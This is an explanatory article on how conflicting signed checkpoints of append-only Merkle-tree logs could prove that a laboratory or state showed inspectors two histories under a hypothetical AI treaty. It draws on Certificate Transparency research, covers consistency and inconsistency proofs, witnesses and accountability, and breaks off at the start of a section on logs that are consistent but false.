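# Conflicting signed log checkpoints as evidence of an AI treaty violation

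## What are signed checkpoints, and why would an AI treaty use them?

A signed checkpoint is a short, digitally signed summary of everything an append-only log contained at one moment. An append-only log is a record whose operator may add entries but never change or remove them. Operators publish checkpoints so that outsiders can later check whether the log is still the one they saw before. If an operator signs two checkpoints that cannot both belong to one growing log, the signatures prove it, and anyone with the operator's public key can check the proof without trusting whoever presents it.

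Under a treaty that restricts AI development, each party could log its training runs and other large computing jobs and give signed checkpoints to inspectors. A pair of conflicting checkpoints would count as evidence against the party whose key signed them. No AI treaty works this way yet. Most practical experience with the method comes from logging the certificates that let a web browser tell a real site from an impostor. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper designed public logs for these certificates at Google after the DigiNotar incident of 2011, when an intruder issued false certificates from the systems of a Dutch certificate company. Their system, Certificate Transparency, is still the most widely deployed of its kind, according to the security blog Educated Guesswork. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) that the same mechanism would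 work for any kind of binary data, given some rule about what may enter the log.

### Hashes, signatures and a log of four entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same message always gives the same value, and nobody can in practice find two different messages that share one. SHA-256, the usual choice for logs, produces 256 bits whether the input is one sentence or a whole training set. The programmer Russ Cox explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) that a hash can work as a commitment: someone who shares a file's hash today cannot pass off a different file as the original next year. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file unless the contents are so short or predictable that an outsider can guess them and check, so a log of secrets should mix some random bytes into each entry. Hash functions can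 also become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had shown a practical way to produce two messages with the same hash.

The operator creates a digital signature with a private key, which stays secret, and everyone else checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes. It does not identify that person, and an accused state has a strong incentive to point this out.

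Operators cover a whole log with one hash by using a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Suppose a laboratory's log has four entries: the start of a training run, a safety test, a large job that runs a finished model for customers, and the end of the training run.

```
             root
           /      \
          p        q
         / \      / \
        a   b    c   d
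        |   |    |   |
entry   1   2    3   4
```

The laboratory hashes each entry on its own, which gives a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q. The hash of p and q is the root hash. If the laboratory later rewrites entry 3, then c comes out different, and so do q and the root. Adding an entry does no such damage to the older values: with a fifth entry, the new root is simply the hash of the old root and the hash of entry 5. (Laurie and colleagues put one fixed byte in front of every entry and a different one in front of every pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner value such as p as an entry.)

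### The checkpoint and its two kinds of proof

C2SP, a project that maintains open specifications for cryptographic software, sets out a common format in *Transparency Log Checkpoints*. In that format a checkpoint of the four-entry log would look like this:

```
lab-a/activity-log
4
(root hash, 44 characters of text)

— lab-a/activity-log (signature)
```

A signed checkpoint gives the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash on separate lines, followed by a blank line and the signature. In certificate logs, the same thing is called a signed tree head. Machine-learning engineers use "checkpoint" for something unrelated, a saved copy of a model partway through training. The format doesn't require a date, so a checkpoint may show what a log contained but not when.

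C2SP forbids an operator from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with any checkpoint it signed before, with no exception for accidents. Two checkpoints are inconsistent if nobody can construct a consistency proof from one to the other.

A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a later checkpoint only adds entries to an earlier one. Suppose an inspector kept the checkpoint from when the log had three entries. Its root was the hash of p and c. The laboratory now supplies p, c and d. The inspector recomputes the old root from p and c, and the new root from p, c and d. If both match the signed values, the first three entries are the same in both versions of the log. She can check this without reading any of them. The list stays short as the log grows. By the formula of Laurie and colleagues, a log of 20 million entries needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes with SHA-256.

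An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 4, the laboratory supplies the entry along with c and p. The inspector hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get q, combines q with p, and compares the result with the signed root.

Both proofs are limited. A laboratory can log a false description of a training run and then validly prove that the description is in the log. A consistency proof connects only the two checkpoints that the inspector holds, so an operator who can tell visitors apart could keep two logs under one name and show each visitor a record that passes every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing fails against an operator who shows different views to different clients. Because their protocol defines no way for clients to compare what they saw, they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

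Cox is more hopeful, because an operator that has once shown a client a false history must keep serving it to that client forever. Each time, the client will demand proof that the new checkpoint is consistent with the history it has already seen. A single comparison with another client, or a single mistake about which client should see which version, exposes the split. The operator signed both versions, so it can disown them only by claiming that someone broke into its systems.

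### Monitors and witnesses

Somebody has to make that comparison, and log designers divide the work between two roles.

In Laurie and colleagues' procedure, a monitor fetches the log's latest checkpoint, checks the signature, downloads every entry, looks through the entries for anything of interest, and recomputes the root hash to check that it matches the signed one. It repeats this as the log grows. If new entries stay unavailable for a long time, the monitor should treat that as misbehaviour too, since an operator could otherwise sign checkpoints covering entries that nobody else can see.

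A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest checkpoint it has approved for each log. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, also from C2SP, an operator seeking approval for a new checkpoint sends it with a consistency proof from the previous one. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof. If the two checkpoints have the same size, it also checks that their root hashes are equal. It then adds its own timestamped signature. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to sign, but it may keep the rejected checkpoint as possible evidence of misbehaviour. This arrangement suits a treaty because the witness never reads the log's entries, so a neutral state could witness a log full of industrial or military secrets and learn little more than how fast it grows.

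C2SP's *tlog cosignature* defines a witness's signature as a statement that, at the given time, the largest consistent checkpoint the witness had seen for that log had that root hash. The signature does not rule out a second history elsewhere. Protection against a split requires signatures from a quorum of witnesses large and independent enough that an operator could not show them different versions. C2SP has not settled how monitors should get checkpoints from witnesses, and an operator might keep monitors on a stale or separate branch if they have no reliable way to do so.

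### What a treaty log would record, and who would keep it

The log's contents would depend on what the treaty restricts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that organisations declare which large computing clusters they own and how they use them. The declarations would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training and usage data, training code, and details such as how heavily the hardware was in use. They define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Laboratories would not hand such material to a rival government, so a log entry would more plausibly hold the time, the cluster, the number of chips and a hash of the code and data, while the laboratory keeps the originals for later checks.

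A treaty that also limited the automation of AI research would need log entries for the work of AI agents, recording each agent's task, the experiments it launched, and how much computing it used. False or missing entries would be much harder to prevent than in a log of big training runs, which are conspicuous and have a beginning and an end. Agents' research may consist of thousands of small jobs, and the parties could argue for years over which of them count.

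The log operator would probably be the party under suspicion, whether a laboratory, a cloud company or a government agency, because it sees the jobs as they start. Other log designs accept the same arrangement. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, each certificate company keeps a log of everything it has issued, and separate cosigners sign views of that log. *CLL* (2026), another internet draft, likewise assumes that the party adding entries also signs the checkpoints, and leaves the checking to outside witnesses. A Merkle tree matters more here than it would with a neutral record-keeper, because an operator that signed each record separately could throw one away and the rest would still look complete.

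A state that wanted to cheat might leave the forbidden run out of its log, which would avoid creating conflicting checkpoints, but other checks make that risky. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe one called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, others verify samples of the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log accounts for only 5 million, the inspectors will ask about the other 2.2 million. To hide the run, the state therefore needs to log a false, harmless-looking entry that accounts for the same number of chip-hours.

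An operator may be tempted to keep two histories of a log once a signed checkpoint covers the real entry for a run. The run may have been lawful when it began and later grown past the limit, or a domestic regulator or paying customer may have demanded an accurate record. The operator then needs an edited history for foreign inspectors but can't discard the true one, because someone else holds checkpoints for it. This is conjecture, since no state has yet had such a log to falsify, but it fits the opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind, a well-resourced government that violates the agreement covertly.

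### Current proposals and the state of diplomacy

Work on authenticating treaty data goes back to the Cold War, when Gustavus Simmons worked on sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working draft by Cankaya, is the most detailed recent design for AI. Cankaya would place simple devices on a data centre's network links to hash all passing traffic. The other side receives only the signed hashes. It can later pick some at random and require the operator to feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation room inside the facility, where computers belonging to each side re-run the work and compare results. In a question to readers, Cankaya also raises the possibility that the devices sign roots of a Merkle structure, so that the operator cannot drop hashes unnoticed on their way out. These signed roots would be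 close to signed checkpoints, but the key would be in a monitoring device rather than with the log operator, which changes who is responsible for a bad signature.

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which AI chips sign certificates of the work they did. Since an operator might delete an incriminating certificate, they suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, or that the certificates be required to add up to the known total of chip-hours. An append-only log with outside witnesses would also guard against deletion.

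These studies offer less guidance on what should happen when records disagree. Scher and Thiergart set enforcement outside their scope. Cankaya treats data that is missing or does not match its hash as an outright failure by the operator. If a re-run gives a different result, however, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical problem, so he calls for an investigation. He leaves its content open, as a partly political question. He warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but he does not say how it would work.

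Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of computing clusters and partial penalties. Their examples of such findings are hints from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies and test anomalies that might have an innocent explanation. Conflicting checkpoints don't fit this list well because the contradiction is certain and only its cause is in doubt.

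Much of the technology for verifying an AI treaty does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues described many as unbuilt or not yet tested against attacks. Logs and checkpoints are among the more mature parts.

As of December 2026, no treaty of the kind these studies envisage is in force, and the diplomacy is less advanced than the engineering. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026).

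## How do two conflicting checkpoints prove that one key signed two histories?

To prove that a key signed two histories, an accuser needs two checkpoints that carry the key's valid signature and describe lists that differ at some position both cover. If the checkpoints cover the same number of entries, a reader can see the disagreement by comparing two short texts. If they cover different numbers, the accuser must also supply some hashes, which take up about a kilobyte for a log of a billion entries.

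### Checkpoints of the same size

Suppose two inspectors visit a laboratory in the same week, and each takes home a signed checkpoint:

```
inspector 1                     inspector 2

lab-a/activity-log              lab-a/activity-log
5000                            5000
7Qk... (root hash)              mX2... (root hash)
```

Anyone who receives both checkpoints can use the laboratory's public key to verify the two signatures, then check that the log names and sizes match and the root hashes differ. Laurie and colleagues define the tree so that the number of entries alone determines its shape, and hashing is deterministic, so a given list of 5,000 entries has exactly one root. Two different roots therefore mean that the key signed two different lists. The lists may differ by one character in one entry or in every entry, and the checkpoints don't show how much.

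This argument holds even if the hash function is weak, because any hash function gives a list only one root, even if a weak one might give another list the same root. Two checkpoints with the same size but different roots would therefore remain good evidence even if researchers broke SHA-256 as they broke SHA-1, provided that the signatures stayed secure. The log names must also match, because an operator may run several logs with one key, and the checkpoints of different logs normally differ.

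### Why a missing consistency proof is not enough

Two inspectors will more often hold checkpoints of different sizes. Suppose checkpoint A covers three entries and checkpoint B covers four. Their roots differ, but they would also differ if the log had only added one entry after checkpoint A. Most pairs of checkpoints from an honest log differ in this way.

If checkpoints A and B conflict, the operator can't produce a consistency proof from A to B, but its failure to do so convinces only the person who asked for the proof. A third party has only the requester's word that she sent the request, that it arrived, and that no valid proof came back. The operator's server may have been down. An accuser acting in bad faith could also discard a valid proof or replace it with random hashes, since a consistency proof is an unsigned list of hashes.

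Designers of other distributed systems make the same distinction. *Multimmit* (2026) describes a protocol by which many computers agree on the order of transactions. In it, two contradictory signed objects count as provable misbehaviour, but a missing answer to a challenge does not, because an honest participant's answer may be late on a slow network. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues are similarly cautious in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020). If the operator's consistency proof fails, a witness can pass the two checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor, but only "for further investigation".

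A treaty could give operators a deadline for answering and treat silence as a breach of the duty to answer. That would be a separate and weaker charge, since the parties could dispute who sent what and when.

### Building the inconsistency proof

Laurie and colleagues define only the consistency proof, but an accuser can use the same kind of hashes to prove that two checkpoints are inconsistent. She takes the hashes from a copy of B's history and shows that this history, truncated to A's size, has a different root from A's.

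The four-entry log from the previous section shows how this works. The laboratory signs checkpoint A when the log holds three entries, with hashes a, b and c. It then replaces the third entry with one whose hash is x, adds a fourth with hash d, and signs checkpoint B.

```
  checkpoint A                checkpoint B
   (3 entries)                 (4 entries)

     root A                      root B
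     /    \                     /      \
    p      c                   p        r
   / \                        / \      / \
  a   b                      a   b    x   d
```

The accuser submits both checkpoints and three hashes: p, x and d. Anyone can then do the following.

1. Hash x and d together, which gives r.
2. Hash p and r together. The result equals the signed root of B, so p, x and d really are parts of the tree that B's signature covers.
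3. Hash p and x together. This is the root that B's history had when it was three entries long. It differs from the signed root of A.

The verifier doesn't need to see c or any of the entries, so an accuser could publish the proof without revealing what the laboratory was doing, provided the entries aren't easy to guess.

Without step 2, an accuser could submit three random values and get a mismatch at step 3 every time. Hashes that rebuild A's root but not B's also prove nothing, because an accuser could take the genuine p and c, add a made-up fourth hash, and blame the operator for the mismatch.

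The argument holds for any two sizes m < n. The sizes determine where each supplied hash sits in the tree. Let L be the list of hashes, and let old(L) and new(L) be the roots that a verifier computes from L at sizes m and n.

```
consistency proof:     new(L) = signed root at n
                       old(L) = signed root at m

inconsistency proof:   new(L) = signed root at n
                       old(L) ≠ signed root at m
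```

No pair of checkpoints can have both a consistency proof and an inconsistency proof. If a pair had both, the two proofs' lists of hashes would lead to the same root at size n. The lists would have to agree at every step down from that root, since otherwise two different inputs would share a hash. Identical lists give the same root at size m, but the consistency proof requires that root to match the signed one, and the inconsistency proof requires it to differ. Unlike the operator's silence, a valid inconsistency proof therefore shows that nobody will ever produce a consistency proof for the pair.

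The accuser usually needs exactly the hashes that a standard consistency proof computed from B's history would contain. The exception is when m is a power of two. The root at size m is then a single hash inside the larger tree, and the standard proof omits it because the recipient already has it in the signed checkpoint. The accuser must include it because B's history has a different value there. For example, if A had covered only two entries, and B's history had a different second entry with hash y, a standard proof would consist of r alone. The accuser would supply r and the combined hash of a and y.

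By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof in a log of n entries has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, even when the accuser has to add the missing root. For a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes with SHA-256. A checkpoint in Meiklejohn and colleagues' design takes 112 bytes: 32 for the root hash, 8 for the size, 8 for a time and 64 for the signature. The evidence against the operator, two checkpoints and a consistency proof, therefore fits into about 1.2 kilobytes. It would take about six kilobytes with the ML-DSA-44 signatures that *Transparency Log Checkpoints* now recommends, which are 2,420 bytes each.

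A somewhat longer proof also locates an entry where the two histories differ. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) recounts a theorem from Scott Crosby's 2009 doctoral thesis. If a consistency proof connects two roots, and inclusion proofs place an entry at the same position under each root, the two entries must be the same. So two valid inclusion proofs for different entries at the same position rule out any consistency proof between the roots. In the example, the accuser would use p to show that c is third under A, and d and p to show that x is third under B. For a billion entries, she might need about 60 hashes instead of 31, plus access to both histories, but investigators would then know which entry to ask about.

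### When the accuser lacks the larger history

A monitor that downloaded every entry behind B can compute the hashes an accuser needs. An inspector who holds only the signed checkpoint B can't compute them, so if the operator refuses to release the entries, she can't prove her suspicion that the two checkpoints conflict. An operator could even sign a random value as a root, with no entries behind it.

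The log might still supply an inconsistency proof itself, by answering a request for a consistency proof with hashes that rebuild B's root but not A's, as p, x and d do.

Refusal also stops working once the history behind A has grown to at least as many entries as B covers and the operator has signed a new checkpoint for it. A monitor with a full copy of that history can then compute what the root at B's size should have been, so the proof needs nothing from the history that the operator is hiding. A laboratory that has to log every large job can hardly stop its official log from growing, so an inspector should keep a suspicious checkpoint even if she can't use it yet.

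### What a signed time would add

C2SP's format doesn't require a date, but Dowling et al. and Meiklejohn et al. both use checkpoints in which the operator signs a time along with the size and the root. Including a signed time could benefit a treaty in several ways.

Comparing the dates and sizes of two checkpoints could reveal a log that shrinks. If one inspector holds a checkpoint for 5,000 entries from last week and another receives one for 4,000 entries dated today, the operator has shown the second inspector an outdated log. The two checkpoints may still be consistent, so the ban in *Transparency Log Checkpoints* doesn't cover this case. The treaty would need its own rule that a later checkpoint may not be smaller than an earlier one.

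Inspectors could also prove that a log operator broke a promise to include an entry. Operators of certificate logs give whoever submits an entry a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. Anyone can prove the omission by showing the promise, a checkpoint dated after the deadline, and a list of entries that matches the checkpoint but lacks the promised one. Without a date in the checkpoint, the operator could answer that the deadline had not yet passed.

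Numbered periods would help most. In *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), a server signs one digest, its equivalent of a root hash, for each numbered period. Two different signed digests for the same period are complete proof of misbehaviour. A treaty might require each operator to sign exactly one checkpoint a day, with the day's number in it. Two different checkpoints for 14 March would then break the rule whatever their sizes, and the accuser would need no extra hashes and no copy of anyone's history. An operator that keeps two histories would have to show each set of inspectors a checkpoint every day, so it would produce such a pair daily.

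The operator chooses the date, however, and can sign a false one. A date under a witness's signature is better evidence of when a checkpoint existed. The signature must also cover the date. C2SP's format permits extra lines after the root hash but advises against them because monitors can't audit their contents. The ML-DSA-44 signature format does not cover those lines.

### Can anyone frame an honest operator?

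A state is unlikely to accept this kind of evidence unless it is confident that its rivals can't fabricate it. The evidence needs a property cryptographers call non-frameability, which means that nobody can produce a valid proof of misbehaviour against an operator that followed the rules and kept its key secret.

Inconsistency proofs have this property under three assumptions, two of which are mathematical. The hash function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The signatures must be unforgeable, meaning that even someone who can get the operator to sign messages of their choice can't produce a valid signature on any other message. The second requirement has to be this strict because inspectors do influence what an operator signs, for instance by asking for an up-to-date checkpoint.

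Diplomats have to settle the third assumption, that everyone agrees on the public key. If the accuser supplies the key, she may have generated it herself. The verifier needs a source the accused can't dispute, such as a treaty annex, to confirm that the key belongs to lab-a/activity-log. The treaty also needs to bind each replacement key to the history signed with the old one. Otherwise, an operator could start a new history whenever it changes keys.

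Under these assumptions, suppose somebody presents a valid inconsistency proof against an honest operator. If the operator never signed one of the two checkpoints, that signature is a forgery. If it signed both, they come from one growing list, so a consistency proof between them exists. A pair of checkpoints can't have both kinds of proof unless somebody has found a hash collision. The chance of framing the operator is therefore at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding a collision. For checkpoints of the same size, it is at most the chance of forging a signature.

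The published theorems use more complex models, and not all of them cover this accusation. Dowling and colleagues proved four results about Certificate Transparency, three of which concern a dishonest log operator. The most relevant one says that the operator cannot present two lists of entries, a root for each, and a valid consistency proof between the roots unless the shorter list is the beginning of the longer one. Their proof of this result gives a procedure that takes any such forgery and walks down the two trees until it finds a hash collision.

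The fourth theorem of Dowling and colleagues protects an honest log operator against a false charge of leaving out an entry it promised to add. In the game that defines the attack, the attacker can have the log promise entries, add them, advance the clock and supply proofs. He wins if he produces a valid promise, a valid checkpoint dated after the deadline, and a matching list of entries without the promised one. Dowling and colleagues show how to turn any winning attacker into one that finds a collision or forges a signature. The theorem doesn't cover a false charge of equivocation.

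*Transparency Overlays and Applications* (Chase and Meiklejohn, 2016) comes closer. It defines an overlay, built from signatures and a commitment to a growing list, that can add a provable log to any existing system, and applies it to Certificate Transparency and Bitcoin. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) reports that this model does include equivocation. According to that paper, every kind of violation leaves evidence that identifies the culprit, and fabricating such evidence is infeasible.

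The most direct result is the first theorem in *Fortress*, by Kucherenko and colleagues. It considers an attacker who controls every user of the system, can send the honest server any messages, and tries to assemble a proof of misbehaviour that passes verification. The attacker's chance of success is at most the chance of forging the server's signature, and is zero if forgeries are excluded. One of the three kinds of proof the paper allows is a pair of different digests for the same period, which closely resembles two conflicting checkpoints of the same size. This explains why the bound has no term for hash collisions.

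These results protect an operator that followed the protocol. An operator whose software signed a second history by accident, as has happened with certificate logs, broke the protocol, and the proof against it is valid. The results also don't protect an operator whose key someone else has used.

### Bringing the two checkpoints together

The proof requires someone to hold both checkpoints. If one inspector has only A and another has only B, neither can prove the deception. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that neither inspector can solve this by being more careful, because an operator that keeps a separate log for each visitor can run each log honestly.

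One honest party that holds both checkpoints is enough to prove the conflict. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) covers combining contributions from many computers without a central authority. In its method, any honest participant that sees both halves of an equivocation builds the proof itself, putting the halves in a fixed order so that every participant produces an identical proof. A treaty body could use the same ordering to avoid counting one incident five times because five states reported it. To be honest in this sense, a party only has to keep what it received and be willing to publish it, whatever its motives. An ally of the accused, however, might hold both checkpoints for years without disclosing them.

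Exchanging checkpoints, which log designers call gossip, doesn't always prevent deception. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) models clients that pass their checkpoints on to an honest monitor. In this model, a dishonest log can still hide an entry from the monitor, but the monitor will notice when a proof fails and can then detect the equivocation and attribute it to the log.

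The simplest arrangement is for inspectors to send each other every checkpoint they receive. Storage is no obstacle, because a state that collected one 112-byte checkpoint a minute from a log for ten years would need about 590 megabytes.

A quorum of witnesses can prevent a split, and Meiklejohn and colleagues work out how large it has to be. Suppose ten states act as witnesses and up to three of them might collude with the accused. Their protocol then requires seven signatures. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members, and at least one of these four is honest. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting checkpoints, so the operator can't collect seven signatures for each. An honest witness that refuses B because it has already approved A holds both checkpoints. If their sizes are equal, the witness has a complete proof. Otherwise it needs the extra hashes from a monitor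 with a copy of the entries.

This protection makes approval less reliable. If three of the ten witnesses refuse to cooperate, the other seven must all be online whenever the operator wants a checkpoint approved. If at most one of the ten states colludes, six signatures are enough, and by the formula in the paper each honest witness needs to be available only 70 per cent of the time. In simulations with a 100-millisecond delay on every message, a new checkpoint received the required signatures in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the setting. The guarantee applies to parties that rely on the same set of witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave changes to that set for future research, but a treaty whose members join, leave and fall out with one another would need a way to handle them.

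Hof and Carle offer an option that requires less cooperation. In their system for distributing software updates, a second log under different management records the first log's root as an ordinary entry. Rival parties to a treaty could record each other's checkpoints this way. Every inspector who reads China's log would then see the checkpoints that American laboratories had sent there, and every inspector who reads an American log would see China's. To hide a split, an American operator would need a Chinese operator to show matching false versions to the right visitors.

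Each of these methods needs a channel that the accused doesn't control, which is hard to arrange if inspectors live on site and use the host country's networks. Kucherenko and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which users of a messaging service communicate through the server they are checking. Signing the messages helps only while everyone has everyone else's correct public key. When a user loses her device and needs a new key, the server can distribute a false key in her name and cut her off from the others without anyone noticing. The researchers conclude that users must make contact outside the system at least once for every such reset, for instance by meeting in person to scan a code.

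With that contact allowed, their second theorem guarantees that, within a fixed number of periods, either all honest users have the same data from the server or at least one holds a publicly verifiable proof against it. Parties to a treaty would want this guarantee. The theorem assumes that users are online in every period, that their circle of contacts never changes, that they start with authentic keys, and that an attacker compromises at most one person in any neighbourhood. Kucherenko and colleagues present the result as a first demonstration that such a system is possible. The theorem is too idealised to show that a real network of inspectors would do as well.

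Dowling and colleagues assumed in 2016 that checkpoints eventually reach everyone, and left open how long this takes. Four years later, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that almost nobody had deployed any of the existing protocols for exchanging checkpoints. Exchange is difficult for web browsers because there are billions of them and comparing what they have received can reveal which sites their users visit. A treaty with a few dozen inspectorates on a fixed list has neither problem. The main decision would be how often the inspectorates compare checkpoints. If they did so only at a quarterly meeting, a laboratory could show two different histories to different inspectorates for three months before anyone could prove it.

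## What does the proof show about a treaty violation, and what does it leave open?

An inconsistency proof shows that one key signed two histories. A state that accuses another of cheating will usually want to allege much more, for example that a laboratory hid a forbidden training run from inspectors with its government's approval. That allegation contains five separate claims:

1. The log's key signed both checkpoints.
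2. The log operator did the signing, and not somebody who had obtained its key.
3. The operator meant to deceive.
4. The entries missing from one of the histories record forbidden activity.
5. The state is responsible for what the operator did.

Anyone with the public key can establish the first claim by computation. The two checkpoints contain almost nothing about the other four.

### What evidence the other four claims need

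To show that the operator signed the checkpoints, investigators need to know who could use the key and how each checkpoint reached the person presenting it. If two inspectors each downloaded a checkpoint from the laboratory's own server, someone who had stolen the key would also have needed control of that server. A checkpoint that arrived in an anonymous email is much weaker evidence against the operator, although its signature is just as valid. Inspectors should therefore record where, when and from whom they received each one.

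Intent is harder to show. The most useful evidence is probably who received which history, because a deceiver has to give each audience the same version every time, while a software fault would not normally split the versions by nationality.

Proving forbidden activity requires the log entries themselves and evidence to check them against, since an entry is only the operator's description of a job. Whether a state is responsible depends on international law's rules for attributing a company's conduct to its government, and on whether the treaty makes each state responsible for every log on its territory.

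An accuser can fail on one of these claims and still be right about a later one. If a government agency copied a private laboratory's key and served a false history itself, the laboratory is innocent but the state is responsible. A software fault might split a log that records a forbidden run, in which case the run took place but nobody tried to deceive inspectors. A laboratory might also deceive inspectors about something lawful, such as an unannounced product. If the treaty body assumed that the laboratory was hiding a forbidden run, it would convict it of the wrong offence.

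### What shared checkpoints can prove in certificate logs

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (September 2026), Timo Treitz and Robert Künnemann worked out what an investigator can establish from shared checkpoints. They modelled the certificate system in Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that the model allows none. The participants in the model are the companies that issue certificates, the log operators, the monitors and the users' browsers. The attacker controls the network and can corrupt participants, but can't break signatures or hashes.

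The proof uses the definition of accountability from Morio and Künnemann's *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (2020). A protocol provides accountability for a security property if, whenever the property fails, the evidence identifies every party that caused the failure by breaking the rules, and nobody else. These parties are identified by a set of tests on the evidence. Each test is a condition with a blank for a name, and a party is blamed if its name makes the condition true.

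Several requirements make this precise. If no test implicates anyone, the property must have held. The attacker must have controlled every party that a test implicates. No smaller group of those parties may be enough to trigger a test, so no one is blamed for a violation that the others could have caused without them. For each test, there must also be a possible case in which only the implicated parties were corrupt.

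The definition separates joint from independent blame. Suppose a laboratory trains a forbidden model on a cloud company's chips, and the cloud company, which runs the log, hides the entry. The run stays hidden because both broke the rules, so they share the blame. If each had committed an offence without needing the other's help, the verdict would list the two separately.

Treitz and Künnemann treat a log as corrupt when it is under the attacker's control, which they model partly through a rule that leaks the log's key to the attacker. A verdict against a log can therefore be correct in their sense without showing whether the operator or someone who stole the key signed the conflicting checkpoints.

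They test two properties. Authenticity means that a browser accepts a certificate only if the issuing company had checked that its contents were true. Transparency means that anyone who later looks in the log for a certificate that a browser accepted will find it. With an honest monitor, the results depend on what browsers pass on to it:

| What the monitor receives from browsers | Can it blame a dishonest log? | Can it blame the certificate company if the log is dishonest? |
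|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Checkpoints | Yes | No |
| Full certificates with the log's signed promises to include them | Yes | Yes |

If browsers don't pass anything on, a dishonest company can issue a false certificate and a dishonest log operator can hide the entry from the monitor, who then finds nothing wrong.

The case of shared checkpoints is closest to the evidence in a treaty dispute. Suppose a browser receives a certificate, a checkpoint, and a valid proof that the certificate is in the log. It sends the checkpoint to a monitor, but the log operator shows the monitor a different history without that certificate. The monitor's consistency check fails and correctly identifies the log as at fault. But the monitor never received the certificate, so it can't determine whether the company that issued it did anything wrong. The certificate may have been legitimate, in which case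 an alarm about a false certificate would be mistaken even though the log did equivocate.

Full certificates close this gap because each one carries the issuing company's signature over its contents. Treitz and Künnemann conclude that the data a protocol discloses determines who can be held accountable. They cite the case against Symantec, a certificate company, as a success for the logs. The logs contained the improper certificates themselves, so outsiders could trace them to Symantec.

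### What this means for a treaty log

In many treaty logs, the suspected laboratory would run the log, so blaming the log would mean blaming the laboratory. The offence would still be unproven, however, because two inspectors with conflicting checkpoints can't show that either history records a forbidden run until someone discloses the entries.

Inspectors can ask the operator for both versions of the first entry where the two histories differ, each with an inclusion proof. The signed roots make this disclosure valuable because the operator can't invent a harmless entry after the accusation, as it would have the wrong hash. The operator can still refuse, or claim to have lost one of the versions.

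If the operator opens the entries, they may be the same job recorded twice with timestamps a second apart. Or one version might describe 12,000 chips training a model for two months, while the other describes the same chips answering customers' questions during that time. At least one description would then be false. That is a more serious finding than equivocation alone, but it doesn't show which description is false.

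Treitz and Künnemann assume that a certificate monitor knows the truth about each certificate, which is realistic because the owner of a website knows which certificates it requested. Treaty inspectors, as outsiders, would have no comparable knowledge of what 12,000 chips were doing in March. They would need the code and data behind the entry's hashes, and might need to re-run part of the work, before they could say that the run broke the treaty.

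Drafters could narrow the gap by requiring more than one signature on each entry. Treitz and Künnemann warn that a log whose contents the certificate company hasn't signed might let a dishonest operator falsely accuse the company. Likewise, a cloud company that runs a treaty log could invent a forbidden job and attribute it to a customer. If the customer must sign a description of each job before it starts, the cloud company can't do this without the customer's key, and the customer can't later deny having given that description.

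A treaty could also place copies of full job records with someone other than the operator, as Chrome does when it sends a random selection of certificates to a monitor at Google. The chance of catching at least one of n false certificates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that each one reaches the auditor. With copies of a random 5 per cent of job records, auditors would have a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one record from a forbidden programme of 60 jobs. For a single large training run the chance would be only 5 per cent, so a treaty covering large runs would have to require copies of the records of all jobs above some size.

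Whoever holds the copies may ignore what they reveal. Certificate Transparency has no way to show that a monitor received a false certificate and did nothing. Treitz and Künnemann therefore add an experimental rule to their model that requires monitors to sign a receipt for every certificate they get. A website owner who discovers a false certificate can use the receipt to blame a monitor that stayed silent. Treitz and Künnemann describe the rule as a demonstration, not a worked-out proposal. The rule would suit a treaty whose inspectors come from both allied and rival states, since a government that shielded an ally would leave a signed record of what it had received.

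### Logs that are consistent and false

A party can avoid equivocation by writing one false history and showing it to everyone. Its consistency proofs all succeed, its witnesses approve every checkpoint, and nobody holds a conflicting pair.

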